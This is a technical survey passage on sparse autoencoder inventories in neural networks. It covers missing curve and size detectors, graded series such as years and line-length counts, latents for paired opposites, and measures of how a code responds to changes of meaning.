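An evolute detector responds to curves that face away from the middle of the patch. The curve detectors in mixed3b respond most strongly to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. A full circle of that radius is 120 pixels across, so a neuron in mixed3b can detect only an arc of it, while a neuron in mixed4a can cover the whole circle.

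Olah and colleagues also found that the same circuit recurs at different sizes. Small curve detectors arranged around a centre excite a small circle detector, and large curve detectors in the same arrangement excite a large one. Their examples are a small circle detector in mixed3a, a medium evolute detector in mixed3b, and large circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a. If the pattern holds, there should also be a medium circle detector in mixed3b and a small evolute detector in mixed3a. Mixed3b does contain circle detectors. The article doesn't show a small evolute detector in mixed3a, but it gives only a selection of examples.

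The pattern changes at the small end of the scale, where the network has no smaller curve detectors to combine. An early circle detector instead combines short edges tangent to the circle. A repeated circuit can therefore help predict sizes in the middle of a series, but is less useful near the ends.

### Sizes in other layers and branches

An inventory of one layer will seem to lack sizes that the network represents in other layers. To study missing curve detectors, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. Even perfect SAEs for these layers would not contain the large circle detectors in mixed4a. Similarly, the fifteen neurons described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* are all in mixed3a, but mixed4a has larger versions.

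The widest patch also differs between branches within a layer. In mixed3b, it is 59 pixels for the 1 × 1 filters, 75 for the 3 × 3 filters and 91 for the 5 × 5 filters. An inventory of the 1 × 1 branch alone could therefore miss the largest shapes that the layer detects.

Branches also specialise by subject. For *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. The 5 × 5 branch seemed to specialise in complex shapes in mixed4a, and in animals with particular poses or positions in mixed4b and mixed4c. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on a 1 × 1 branch. The specialisation was only partial, since the 5 × 5 branch usually accounted for 40–60% of the representation of features that detect animal parts in mixed4d. Bozoukov therefore trained on whole layers. The paper gives examples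 rather than a full classification.

A missing size is therefore weak evidence of a gap until researchers check the other branches and the neighbouring layers. The same may apply to numbers in language models. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that representations of number emerge progressively, with small counts in the lower layers.

### What text statistics predict for a series with ends

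Years in a text can be shifted to the next year, as months can to the next month, but the last year in the series has no successor, so these shifts do not form a group. The main assumption of the theory for months can still hold, because how often two years appear together may depend only on the number of years between them. Karkada and colleagues found that this describes years in Wikipedia well, with co-occurrence falling roughly exponentially as that number grows.

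They then derived the shape that the years should form. Place the years evenly on a line from −1 to 1, and let σ again be the distance over which the kernel falls to about 37% of its value. If there are many years, each principal component is a sine or cosine wave, as it is for months. But the frequencies are no longer whole numbers. The frequency k of component n satisfies

k = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk) for odd n

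k = nπ/2 + arctan(k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²)) for even n

and the component's size is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²k²). The table shows the solutions for σ = 0.5, a quarter of the length of the series.

| Component | Cycles from one end to the other | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 35% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.62 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 7% |

In a graded series such as years, no two components match, unlike the waves on a circle, which come in pairs with the same frequency and size. The first component separates early years from late ones, and the second separates the middle of the series from both ends, so plotting one against the other gives an open loop. Later components add ripples to this curve. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curve in word embeddings and in a language model's activations.

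A gap in the middle of a graded series is easier to fill than one at an end. A researcher can estimate the direction for 1850 from the years on both sides of it, but has to extrapolate for the first or last year.

The theory also suggests that a dictionary can lose precision without losing any particular year. Karkada and colleagues proved that when a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activity) reads a position from the r strongest components, its squared error can fall about as fast as 1/r for evenly spaced words on a scale that wraps round. The error for years in Wikipedia embeddings followed the predicted trend. A dictionary that reproduces only the strongest components might therefore preserve the century but blur the exact year throughout the series.

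Language models do not always represent a graded quantity as an orderly series of features. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric magnitude in three models. They found one-dimensional series, with features covering successive ranges, only when the model could work out the value from the current token. Tasks that required combining information from several positions, or extracting meaning, gave higher-dimensional or incoherent representations.

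### Character counts

The most detailed study of a graded series in a language model concerns line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains to predict whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

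They averaged the activity of each latent in a 10-million-latent crosscoder at every character count, and found ten latents whose average varied smoothly and strongly with the count. Each was active over a limited range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten were active.

The researchers also averaged the layer's activity at each of the 150 counts. These averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of the variation in six dimensions. A reconstruction from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. Someone who expected one latent per count would report 140 missing latents, even though the ten represent the counts well.

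The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. When the researchers replaced the activity in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, those predictions changed. Removing the six dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

Because latents cover wider ranges of counts later in the line, a space of 20 characters between the preferred counts of neighbouring latents would leave a gap near the start of a line but might leave none near the end. Which latents to expect also depends on how precisely the model represents the count. Probes trained to read the count from an early layer had a typical error of five characters, so there is no reason to expect a separate latent for a count of exactly 87.

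In one part of the mechanism, certain attention heads, which move information between tokens, help the model estimate how many characters remain in the line. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. After finding this head, the researchers predicted that others must exist to complete the curve, and they found several that peaked at different distances. They were predicting heads rather than latents, but they used the same reasoning as a search for a gap in an inventory.

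The study also found latents that respond to short, medium or long tokens, but none of them is active on certain common tokens. This gap may not be real. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that latents specific to those tokens also encode their length, much as a "Canada" latent might also encode "country".

Labels are a poor guide in such searches. Gurnee and colleagues first saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on artificial text. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, found that automatically generated labels often missed a latent's role in counting. A search for labels such as "character count" could therefore produce many false gaps, so researchers should search by measured responses instead.

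### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues call it compact capture when a small fixed group of latents represents a whole manifold, and shattering when each latent covers its own section of it. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many latents with overlapping ranges represent the manifold together.

Their definition of capture uses the number of dimensions that a manifold spans, k. A circle has k = 2, although a single angle specifies each point, and a helix has k = 3. An SAE captures the manifold with precision ε if there is a set S of at most k latents for which

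‖x(t) − Σ zᵢ(t)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every t

Here t is the position on the manifold, x(t) is the manifold's contribution to the activity, and the sum runs over the latents in S.

Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture is possible when the SAE has low error, the dictionary contains k directions that span the manifold's space, and the cosine similarity between any two dictionary directions is below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 0.33 for a circle but only 0.09 for the character counts, which span six dimensions, and a large dictionary is unlikely to stay below 0.09. The proof also assumes an idealised method of choosing latents in place of the trained encoder.

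Even in the best case, the number of latents may differ from k. Latents cannot have negative strengths, so reaching every side of a circle centred on zero takes at least three of them, unless the decoder's constant term shifts the centre. The small SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on circles of varying strength used about four.

To test the three cases, Bhalla and colleagues generated synthetic data from 48 known manifolds, made up of six variants of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Every data point was the sum of points from four of the manifolds, in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

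They then scored each SAE by choosing the few latents whose directions best matched a manifold and measuring how much of the manifold's variance those latents alone explained. With the fewest active latents, unrelated manifolds shared latents. With slightly more, compact groups of latents appeared, and with many more, the SAE spread each manifold across redundant latents.

The best score came with about four active latents, which is surprising because four of these manifolds together span between ten and eleven dimensions on average. A separate analysis of which latents were active together found the clearest groups with eight to sixteen active latents. The benchmark is therefore evidence for a middle range, but the best setting depends on the measure.

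Bhalla and colleagues next trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The test prompts varied one quantity at a time, such as the year, a person's age or the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. For each manifold, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions. They concluded that the SAEs were diluting the manifolds.

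Years show why a search for one latent per value can fail. Most of the SAEs had some latents that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that were active for a particular decade. Together, a latent for the 1980s and one for years ending in 7 identify 1987. In principle, about 30 such latents could identify all 199 years in the test, without any latent for an individual year.

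The latents divide temperature differently. Goodfire's account of the work describes one latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", that is active at the cold end of the scale, and another for extreme heat. Moving the model's activity gradually along the temperature curve smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "burning". The model therefore represents intermediate temperatures whether or not any single latent does.

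### Grouping latents by when they are active

If a series is split across many latents, researchers need to work out which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by grouping latents with similar directions. But latents that cover distant parts of a scale may point in different directions, so Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active.

They set s to 1 for each active latent and −1 for each inactive one, and fit an Ising model, borrowed from physics, to the resulting patterns:

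p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number h accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and J measures the direct link between two latents after controlling for all the others. In compact capture, J is mostly positive within a group because the latents are active together. In shattering, J is mostly negative because when one latent is active, the others are not. In dilution, the signs are mixed. An algorithm then finds groups with strong links of either sign, and the researchers check whether each group's activity varies mainly along a few dimensions.

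One test compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is separated the three groups most clearly. The similarity of the latents' directions separated them less clearly. The test was small, but the full method also recovered temperature, colour and political bias without supervision, and found a previously unknown series for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

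Bhalla and colleagues consider the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct. If the method leaves one latent out of a temperature group, the part of the scale that latent covers will look empty. A gap in a group is therefore a reason to check the whole dictionary, but it doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks the latent.

### The number of latents depends on frequency

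The number of latents in a group is also a poor measure of how well it covers a scale. In the mathematical model by Michaud and colleagues, the best number n of latents for a series depends on the share p of inputs in which it occurs:

n ∝ p^(1/(1+β))

As before, β describes how quickly extra latents for the same series stop helping. If β = 0.1, a series that occurs 100 times as often as another receives about 66 times as many latents, even if both are equally long and detailed. Under this model, a series may have many latents only because it is common.

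Latents crowd onto common series only if β is smaller than α, which describes how quickly features become rare. It is unclear whether β is smaller than α in real SAEs. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. They found this only when every point had the same strength.

Their estimates of α are also uncertain. In SAEs for Gemma 2, latent frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 to −0.74, which they interpret as an α of 0.5 to 0.7. However, their formula makes the slope −(1 + α), so these measurements would give a negative α, outside the range where the model predicts crowding. Estimates based on how language models improve with size are between 0.07 and 0.34.

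Other evidence suggests crowding is not universal. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts into very similar ranges. Some extra latents appeared, but they added information about the line. For example, of three latents that covered about 20–45 characters, one was active for all line widths, another mainly for wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line.

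Duplicates can also inflate a count. In several SAEs for Gemma 2, Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 latents that pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. In the one SAE where they examined these pairs, one latent in each pair never activated across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did activate responded to single digits or letters, so a count of directions for digits would have included unused ones.

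### Measuring coverage

For a graded series, a better measure is how well the inventory represents the worst-covered value. Two invented inventories for ages from 0 to 100 illustrate this. In both, each latent has the bell-shaped response used in the worked example for curves, with a peak of 1 and a tuning width of 10 years. Inventory A has six latents, 20 years apart. Inventory B has twelve, with one every five years from 0 to 50 and one at 100. In this example, 95% of the ages in the text are spread evenly below 50, and the rest are spread evenly above it. The table uses the strongest response of any latent at each age.

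| Inventory | Latents | Average, weighted by frequency | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| B | 12 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

B has more latents and a higher average, but almost no response at age 75. The lowest response at any age reveals this gap because it doesn't depend on how common each age is. This measure also works when the latents' ranges widen, since a broad latent counts toward every value it covers.

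However, a strong response at every value does not guarantee that the inventory can distinguish the values. A single latent that is equally active for all ages would score 1 everywhere. A stricter measure compares the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction:

W = max over t of ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² / V

As in the error measure for months, x(t) is the average activity and x̂(t) is its reconstruction, both after subtracting the average for the whole series and keeping only the dimensions that the series spans. A latent that responds equally to every age therefore contributes nothing to x̂(t).

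The denominator V is the average of ‖x(t)‖² over all the values, whereas the measure for months used each month's own squared length. That works for months because they lie at roughly the same distance from the centre. The members of an open series lie at different distances, and dividing by a very small squared length could make a minor error look like a gap.

Bhalla and colleagues' definition of capture also requires a small error at every point, but they report a score averaged over each manifold. An SAE could therefore score well and still fail on a short stretch of the scale. Calculating W from the same data would reveal such a failure, and plotting the error against t would show where it occurs.

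Coverage may also vary less between SAEs than the list of latents does. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for the same layer and found that their activity along a given manifold matched well, even though their latents' directions matched poorly. Two SAEs could therefore represent the same ages even if one has six latents for age and the other has twelve.

The test values should be no closer together than the network can distinguish, which is about five characters for character counts. To test sizes in an image network, researchers would draw circles from a few pixels wide to the full width of the image and record the strongest response to each circle in any layer or branch. A size would count as a possible gap only if the response was weak in every layer and branch.

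## Paired opposites and changes of meaning

The smallest family in which a missing member can be predicted has two members, a feature and its opposite. Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout a text turns a statement about the left knee into one about the right knee, and swapping them again restores the original. The swap and the identity transformation form a group of two elements, so a feature's orbit has two members, or one if the swap leaves the feature unchanged. If a decomposition has a latent for "left knee", we can expect one for "right knee", much as we can expect an image network with a detector for dog heads facing left to have one for heads facing right. A latent for knees in general has no expected partner because the swap leaves it unchanged.

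Other opposites, such as mild and severe pain or "the test is positive" and "the test is not positive", are less symmetric because writers use the two sides differently. Most statements are not negated, so a network may represent negation and have no separate feature for its absence. The prediction is therefore safer for left and right than for affirmed and negated statements.

### Why one axis can need two latents

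Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, and the severity of pain moves it along a line. Severe pain gives (0.6, 0.8), mild pain gives (−0.6, −0.8), and pain of unstated severity gives (0, 0). An SAE has one latent for this line, whose encoder weights and decoder direction are both (0.6, 0.8), with no bias terms. For severe pain, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the SAE rebuilds the activity exactly. For mild pain, the sum is −1. The encoder replaces negative results with zero, so the SAE rebuilds mild pain as (0, 0), the same as pain of unstated severity. To represent mild pain, the SAE needs a second latent with the direction (−0.6, −0.8), or a latent that can go negative.

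| Pain | Weighted sum | One ordinary latent | Two ordinary latents | One signed latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Unstated | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Mild | −1 | 0 | (0, 1) | −1 |

If mild pain is rare, leaving out the second latent adds little to the average error, as with other rare features.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of loss with artificial data in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their data had two-way axes on which positive values were more common than negative ones and tended to be larger. To compare an SAE's estimates with the true values, they calculated the factor that would best convert one into the other, which should be 1. For an ordinary SAE with 128 latents, the factor was 0.59 on the positive side and −0.05 on the negative side, which is so close to zero that the negative estimates were almost useless. With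 256 latents, the factors were 1.02 and 1.04.

However, a single latent sometimes covers a whole axis. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the best ordinary SAE uses one latent for a variable that is zero on more than half of inputs, and two latents with opposite directions for a denser one. The sparsity penalty helps explain this. The decoder's constant term sets a starting point b on the axis, and representing a value v then takes a total strength of |v − b|. The average strength is smallest when b is the median value. For example, if 80% of sentences are affirmative (value 0) and 20% are negated (value 1), the median is 0. No value lies below it, so one latent for negation covers the whole axis. Reporting the lack of a separate "affirmed" latent as a gap would therefore be a mistake.

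If the values are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the median is 0. Two latents then have an average total strength of 0.5, while a single latent starting from −1 has an average strength of 1.

### Opposite directions without opposite meanings

Ordinary SAEs do learn pairs of latents with opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They gave each latent i a score,

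sᵢ = max over j of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where w stands for a latent's encoder weights and d for its decoder direction. If another latent has nearly opposite weights and a nearly opposite direction, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers did not find any. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The researchers saw the same trend in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and in two types of SAE.

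These pairs seem to reflect the network rather than a quirk of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the layer's activity and trained a new SAE on the rest, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents.

The two latents in a pair need not have opposite meanings. In one document, one latent was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another document, one of the same two latents was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference. The researchers suggest that such pairs track the current topic, whatever it is. A network can also store two unrelated rare features in opposite directions to save space, as happened in the toy models of superposition. It may also store "left" and "right" in two directions that are not opposite. The direction −d is therefore a reasonable first place to look for the opposite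 of a latent with direction d, but finding a latent there proves little until someone checks which inputs activate it.

The sign of the cosine similarity matters when matching latents to features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined two SAEs trained on a toy network with known features, some of which had opposite directions. The matching accepted latents that pointed in the opposite direction to the feature. One latent matched two opposite features almost perfectly (0.9998, with the wrong sign for one of them) but was active for only one. Five such pairs accounted for all the features that seemed to have been found but whose latents had no effect. A search for missing opposites should therefore keep the sign and check that each latent is active on the right inputs.

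### Latents that can go negative

A signed latent can represent both halves of an axis. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) changed the TopK rule so that the SAE keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. In sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

They compared this design with TopK and JumpReLU on two layers in each of four language models. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The signed SAEs usually reconstructed the activity more accurately and scored highest in 40 of 48 comparisons on six tasks. They were also the best in every layer at removing a spurious correlation, such as a classifier's use of gender to predict a person's profession. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reports that the pairs of opposite dense latents also disappear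 in signed SAEs.

Wieciech and colleagues gave each latent a positive and a negative threshold, between which it is inactive. They calculated how much space this could save. If a share p of all features come in exactly opposite pairs, a dictionary that needs H ordinary latents needs only

H(1 − p/2)

signed ones. For example, if half of the features are paired, 24,576 signed latents can replace 32,768 ordinary ones.

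In the language models Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, signed SAEs with 16,384 latents explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs with 32,768, or slightly more. Ordinary SAEs with 16,384 latents also came within 0.02 of the signed ones, which weakens the evidence for opposites. The clearer benefit of the signed SAEs was that they had far fewer permanently inactive latents than the larger ordinary SAEs.

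The researchers also ran a blinded test of whether the inputs on a latent's two sides had opposite meanings. A nameable opposition was rare, both for signed latents and for pairs of ordinary latents with nearly opposite directions. One signed latent contrasted the phrase "Parent Revolution" with media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Such combinations can arise because sharing a latent saves space even when two features are unrelated. For two equally common features that never occur together, with a cosine similarity c of zero or less, the best shared direction misses a share of their activity equal to

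(1 + c)/2

Pairing exact opposites (c = −1) in one latent loses nothing, while pairing features at right angles (c = 0) loses half. An SAE with few latents may still pair features that aren't exact opposites, despite some loss. A latent that is positive for severe pain may then be negative for something other than mild pain, so researchers have to inspect both its positive and negative activations.

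### Measuring the response to a change of meaning

Balogh takes an approach that does not require anyone to identify latents. It starts from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the patient received 3 doses" and "the patient received 8 doses", and measures how far the SAE's code moves between them. (The code is the list of all the latents' strengths.)

The idea comes from check digits, which are extra digits that help computers detect typing errors in identity numbers. Some check-digit schemes cannot detect certain errors, such as exchanging two particular neighbouring digits, because the altered number still passes the check. The set of transformations that a code cannot detect is its stabiliser. If G is a group of transformations and F turns an input x into a code, then

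Stab(G, F) = {g in G : F(gx) = F(x) for every input x}

Let E be the set of changes that matter for some purpose, together with the identity e, which changes nothing. Balogh's condition is

Stab(G, F) ∩ E = {e}

Every change that matters must also change the code. This requirement is the opposite of invariance. If a code is invariant to exchanging left and right, for example, a doctor cannot use it to tell which knee to treat.

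A trained SAE rarely gives two different sentences exactly the same code, so a practical test needs a graded measure. For sentence pair i, with codes z and z′, the response is

Dᵢ = ‖zᵢ′ − zᵢ‖ / (‖zᵢ‖ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A response of 0.1 means that the code moved by 10% of its original length.

Balogh summarises the responses in two ways. The weakest-fifth average is the mean of the lowest 20% of responses. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, measures how unevenly the code responds across K pairs with a mean response of D̄:

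V = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Dᵢ − Dⱼ| / (2K²D̄)

It is 0 when all the responses are equal and approaches 1 when a single pair out of many accounts for the whole response.

Suppose five pairs have responses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.4. The differences between them add up to 4.0, and the double sum counts each difference twice, so V = 8.0 / (2 × 25 × 0.4) = 0.4. The table compares this case with three others.

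| Responses | Mean | Weakest-fifth average | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last row has a perfect V even though the code hardly responds to anything. Dividing every response by ten doesn't change V, as the first and third rows show. Balogh acknowledges this and reports V together with the weakest-fifth average.

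### Training an SAE to respond evenly

Balogh added V, multiplied by a constant, to the usual SAE loss so that training would also reward even responses. The language models did not change. The experiments used one layer each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, with 4,096 latents per SAE. Balogh recorded the SAE code at the last token of each sentence.

There were 600 sentence pairs in 16 families. Six general families had 50 pairs each: negation, numbers, synonyms, typing errors, word order and word substitution. Ten medical families had 30 pairs each and covered changes such as left to right, mild to severe, one drug to another and milligrams to grams. Only some families consist of opposites, and in the others a sentence has many possible alternatives.

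The table shows how three training objectives changed the results compared with an ordinary SAE. The MDL objective favours codes with a short description.

| Model | Weakest fifth, JumpReLU | Weakest fifth, MDL | Weakest fifth, even responses | V, even responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.0001 | −0.0003 | +0.056 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.0005 | −0.0006 | +0.130 | −0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.0005 | −0.0007 | +0.132 | −0.24 |

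JumpReLU and MDL also changed V by less than 0.001, so changing how an SAE enforces sparsity did not noticeably improve its response to the changes of meaning it registered most weakly. Training for even responses did improve it, with almost no effect on reconstruction of ordinary web text. The average response also rose in most families, so the SAE had not become even by responding less to everything.

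The weakest-fifth average also rose, by 0.026 to 0.040, on 18 kinds of change unlike any in the training pairs. But training on only one of the six general families left responses to the other five largely unchanged, so users of the method still have to decide in advance which changes matter.

A code may respond weakly because the layer's activity barely changed, not because the SAE missed something. Balogh therefore also divided the relative movement of the code by the relative movement of the activity. The results were less favourable by this measure, with the weakest-fifth average falling by between 0.11 and 0.16 in all three models. The new SAEs responded more evenly, but for some pairs they seem to have reflected a smaller share of the change in the network.

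The SAEs were also unusually dense. In the ordinary SAE for GPT-2, about 35% of the latents (around 1,400) were active on a typical input, compared with fewer than 300 in the much larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The results may not carry over to larger, sparser SAEs.

### Whether the meaning can be read from the code

A larger response is useful only if it makes the two meanings easier to tell apart. Balogh tested this with probes trained on either the layer's activity or a code. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen negated sentence above a randomly chosen affirmative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen, on sentence templates that the probe had not seen, the scores were:

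| What the probe read | Score |
|---|---|
| The layer's activity | 1.00 |
| Ordinary SAE's code | 0.85 |
| Code trained for even responses | 0.91 |

This is the study's best evidence of a loss caused by an SAE. A simple probe could read negation perfectly from the network, but some of that information was harder to recover from the ordinary code. The new code recovered part of it. However, the size of the loss depends on the experiment. In a separate run on Qwen, an ordinary code scored 1.00 on negation, and training for even responses on negation alone reduced the score to 0.81.

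Weak responses tended to mark harder cases. Among 78 negation pairs in Qwen, the probe was less confident in the right answer for the 16 pairs with the weakest responses (0.30, against 0.59 for the rest). But it still classified 15 of those 16 correctly, and 55 of the other 62. A weak response is a reason to look more closely at a pair, but it does not show that the code fails to distinguish the two sentences.

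In the example of 3 and 8 doses, probes could recover the dose perfectly from the activity and the ordinary codes of all three models. With the new codes, their scores fell by 0.04 to 0.16. Balogh explains that a digit is visible in the text itself, so the ordinary codes had no weakness to repair.

Balogh also tested the SAEs, without further training, on sentence pairs from real chest X-ray reports. The table lists the weakest-fifth average for the ordinary SAE first, then for the SAE trained for even responses.

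| Change | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.016 → 0.020 | 0.030 → 0.040 |
| Left or right | 0.0024 → 0.0034 | 0.0034 → 0.0043 |
| Severity | 0.0044 → 0.0077 | 0.012 → 0.015 |
| Anatomical direction | 0.0017 → 0.0025 | 0.0021 → 0.0027 |

All eight averages rose, but most remained very small. In the weakest Qwen pairs, changing the side of the body still moved the code by only about 0.4% of its length. For negation and for left and right, the absolute movement of Qwen's weakest pairs fell, and the relative response rose only because the codes became shorter. Qwen's reconstruction error on these pairs also increased, from less than 0.01 to about 0.04 of the squared size of the activity.

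Probes on the reports showed no reliable benefit. For negation, the change in score was too small to distinguish from zero. For left and right, the probe's confidence on the weakest pairs barely changed with GPT-2 and Qwen, but fell by 0.075 with Gemma 2 (95% interval: 0.012 to 0.163). Balogh attributes these left-right results to how well the ordinary code already separated the two directions. That would explain why the new code brought no improvement, but it explains the drop with Gemma 2 less convincingly.

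### Why a response does not establish a pair of latents

A code can respond strongly to a change even if the dictionary lacks one of the two sides. In the example of mild and severe pain, changing "severe" to "mild" gives the following responses.

| Dictionary | Code for severe pain | Code for mild pain | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Severe" latent only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One latent for each side | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
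| One signed latent | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The first dictionary meets the stabiliser condition, since the code moves by its full length, but it has no latent for mild pain. The order of the sentences also matters. If the mild pain sentence comes first, the first dictionary's code has length zero, so D becomes enormous. Other active latents would prevent this in a real SAE, but the response would still depend on which sentence came first.

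A third, neutral sentence would make it possible to test each side separately. One could compare "the patient has pain" with versions that say "mild pain" and "severe pain". If x₀ is the layer's activity for the neutral sentence, xₛ its activity for side s, and x̂ the SAE's reconstruction, the error for that side is

Eₛ = ‖(x̂ₛ − x̂₀) − (xₛ − x₀)‖² / ‖xₛ − x₀‖²

For the dictionary with only a "severe" latent, this measure gives 0 for severe pain and 1 for mild pain, which identifies mild pain as the missing half. The measure works for signed and ordinary latents, and for a side that several latents represent together. It requires the network to distinguish each side from the neutral case. It cannot test negation in the same way, because every version of a statement is either affirmed or negated. Balogh's pairs do not include neutral sentences.

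Balogh's families include typing errors and synonyms, such as "happy" and "glad". These changes mostly leave the meaning intact, so for many purposes a code should ignore them. With Gemma 2, training for even responses more than tripled the average response to typing errors and raised the response to synonyms by about half. A separate test measured how well the codes distinguished changes of meaning from harmless rewordings. The new codes did somewhat better for Gemma 2 and Qwen, with scores 0.04 and 0.05 higher, but not for GPT-2.

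In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) build this distinction into the decomposition. They take the difference between a layer's activity for a sentence and for an edited version of it. Training rewards a small set of directions for rebuilding the differences caused by changes of meaning, and penalises any response to those caused by paraphrases. A direction's strength can be negative, so a single direction can represent both the change from "mild" to "severe" and the reverse, which produce opposite differences. The resulting list of ways meaning can change could supply pairs to test in an ordinary dictionary, but it would not show whether that dictionary has a latent for each side of a pair.

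## When the network itself lacks the predicted feature

A gap is an error in the inventory only if the network represents the missing feature. The network may not, because symmetric training data make complete families of features more likely but don't guarantee them. In the best-studied counterexample, a network learned 5 of the 56 members of a family.

### Symmetric data and lopsided networks

Suppose a training set contains every image in all four quarter-turn orientations, with the same label each time, and training starts from random weights. If we rotate every first-layer filter in one set of starting weights by 90 degrees, training produces a rotated version of the original network, because rotating the whole training set leaves the set unchanged. If the two sets of starting weights are equally likely, so are the two trained networks.

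This argument requires the data, the random starting weights and the training rule all to be symmetric. Even then, it applies to the distribution of trained networks, not to each network. If each network has room for only three of the four edge detectors, each detector could be missing from a quarter of the trained networks. The distribution is then symmetric even though no individual network is, and a list of the three detectors in any one network would be complete.

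Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved a strong version of this result in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of many networks trained from different starting weights. If the networks are infinitely wide and the training data include every transformed copy of each example (full augmentation), this average is equivariant at every stage of training, even on inputs unlike the training data.

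They tested this on a model of a magnet, a 5 × 5 grid whose energy does not change when the grid makes a quarter turn. As the grid turned, predictions on unfamiliar inputs varied by about 0.8% of a typical energy for large ensembles of wide networks, and by 82% for individual networks. The theorem is also about outputs, and in the infinitely wide limit training barely changes a network's internal features, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a complete family in any particular network. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that augmentation combined with regularisation, an added constraint on training, can make a single trained model equivariant.

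### When equivariant outputs imply equivariant layers

If a network's output is exactly equivariant, its layers often have to be equivariant too. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves this under the main assumption that the network's parameters are identifiable. Parameters are identifiable if two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons within a layer.

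The proof is short. Let f be an equivariant network with first-layer weights W, and g a rotation. Rotate the input before the first layer and undo the rotation after the last one. The new network computes

g⁻¹f(gx) = g⁻¹g f(x) = f(x)

This is the same function as before, but its first-layer weights are now Wg. By identifiability, Wg must be a reordering of W:

Wg = PW

where P reorders the neurons and, for some types of neuron, flips signs. Each row of W is one filter, so every rotated filter must equal another filter in the layer, up to a sign. This would establish the first premise of the completeness argument for that layer.

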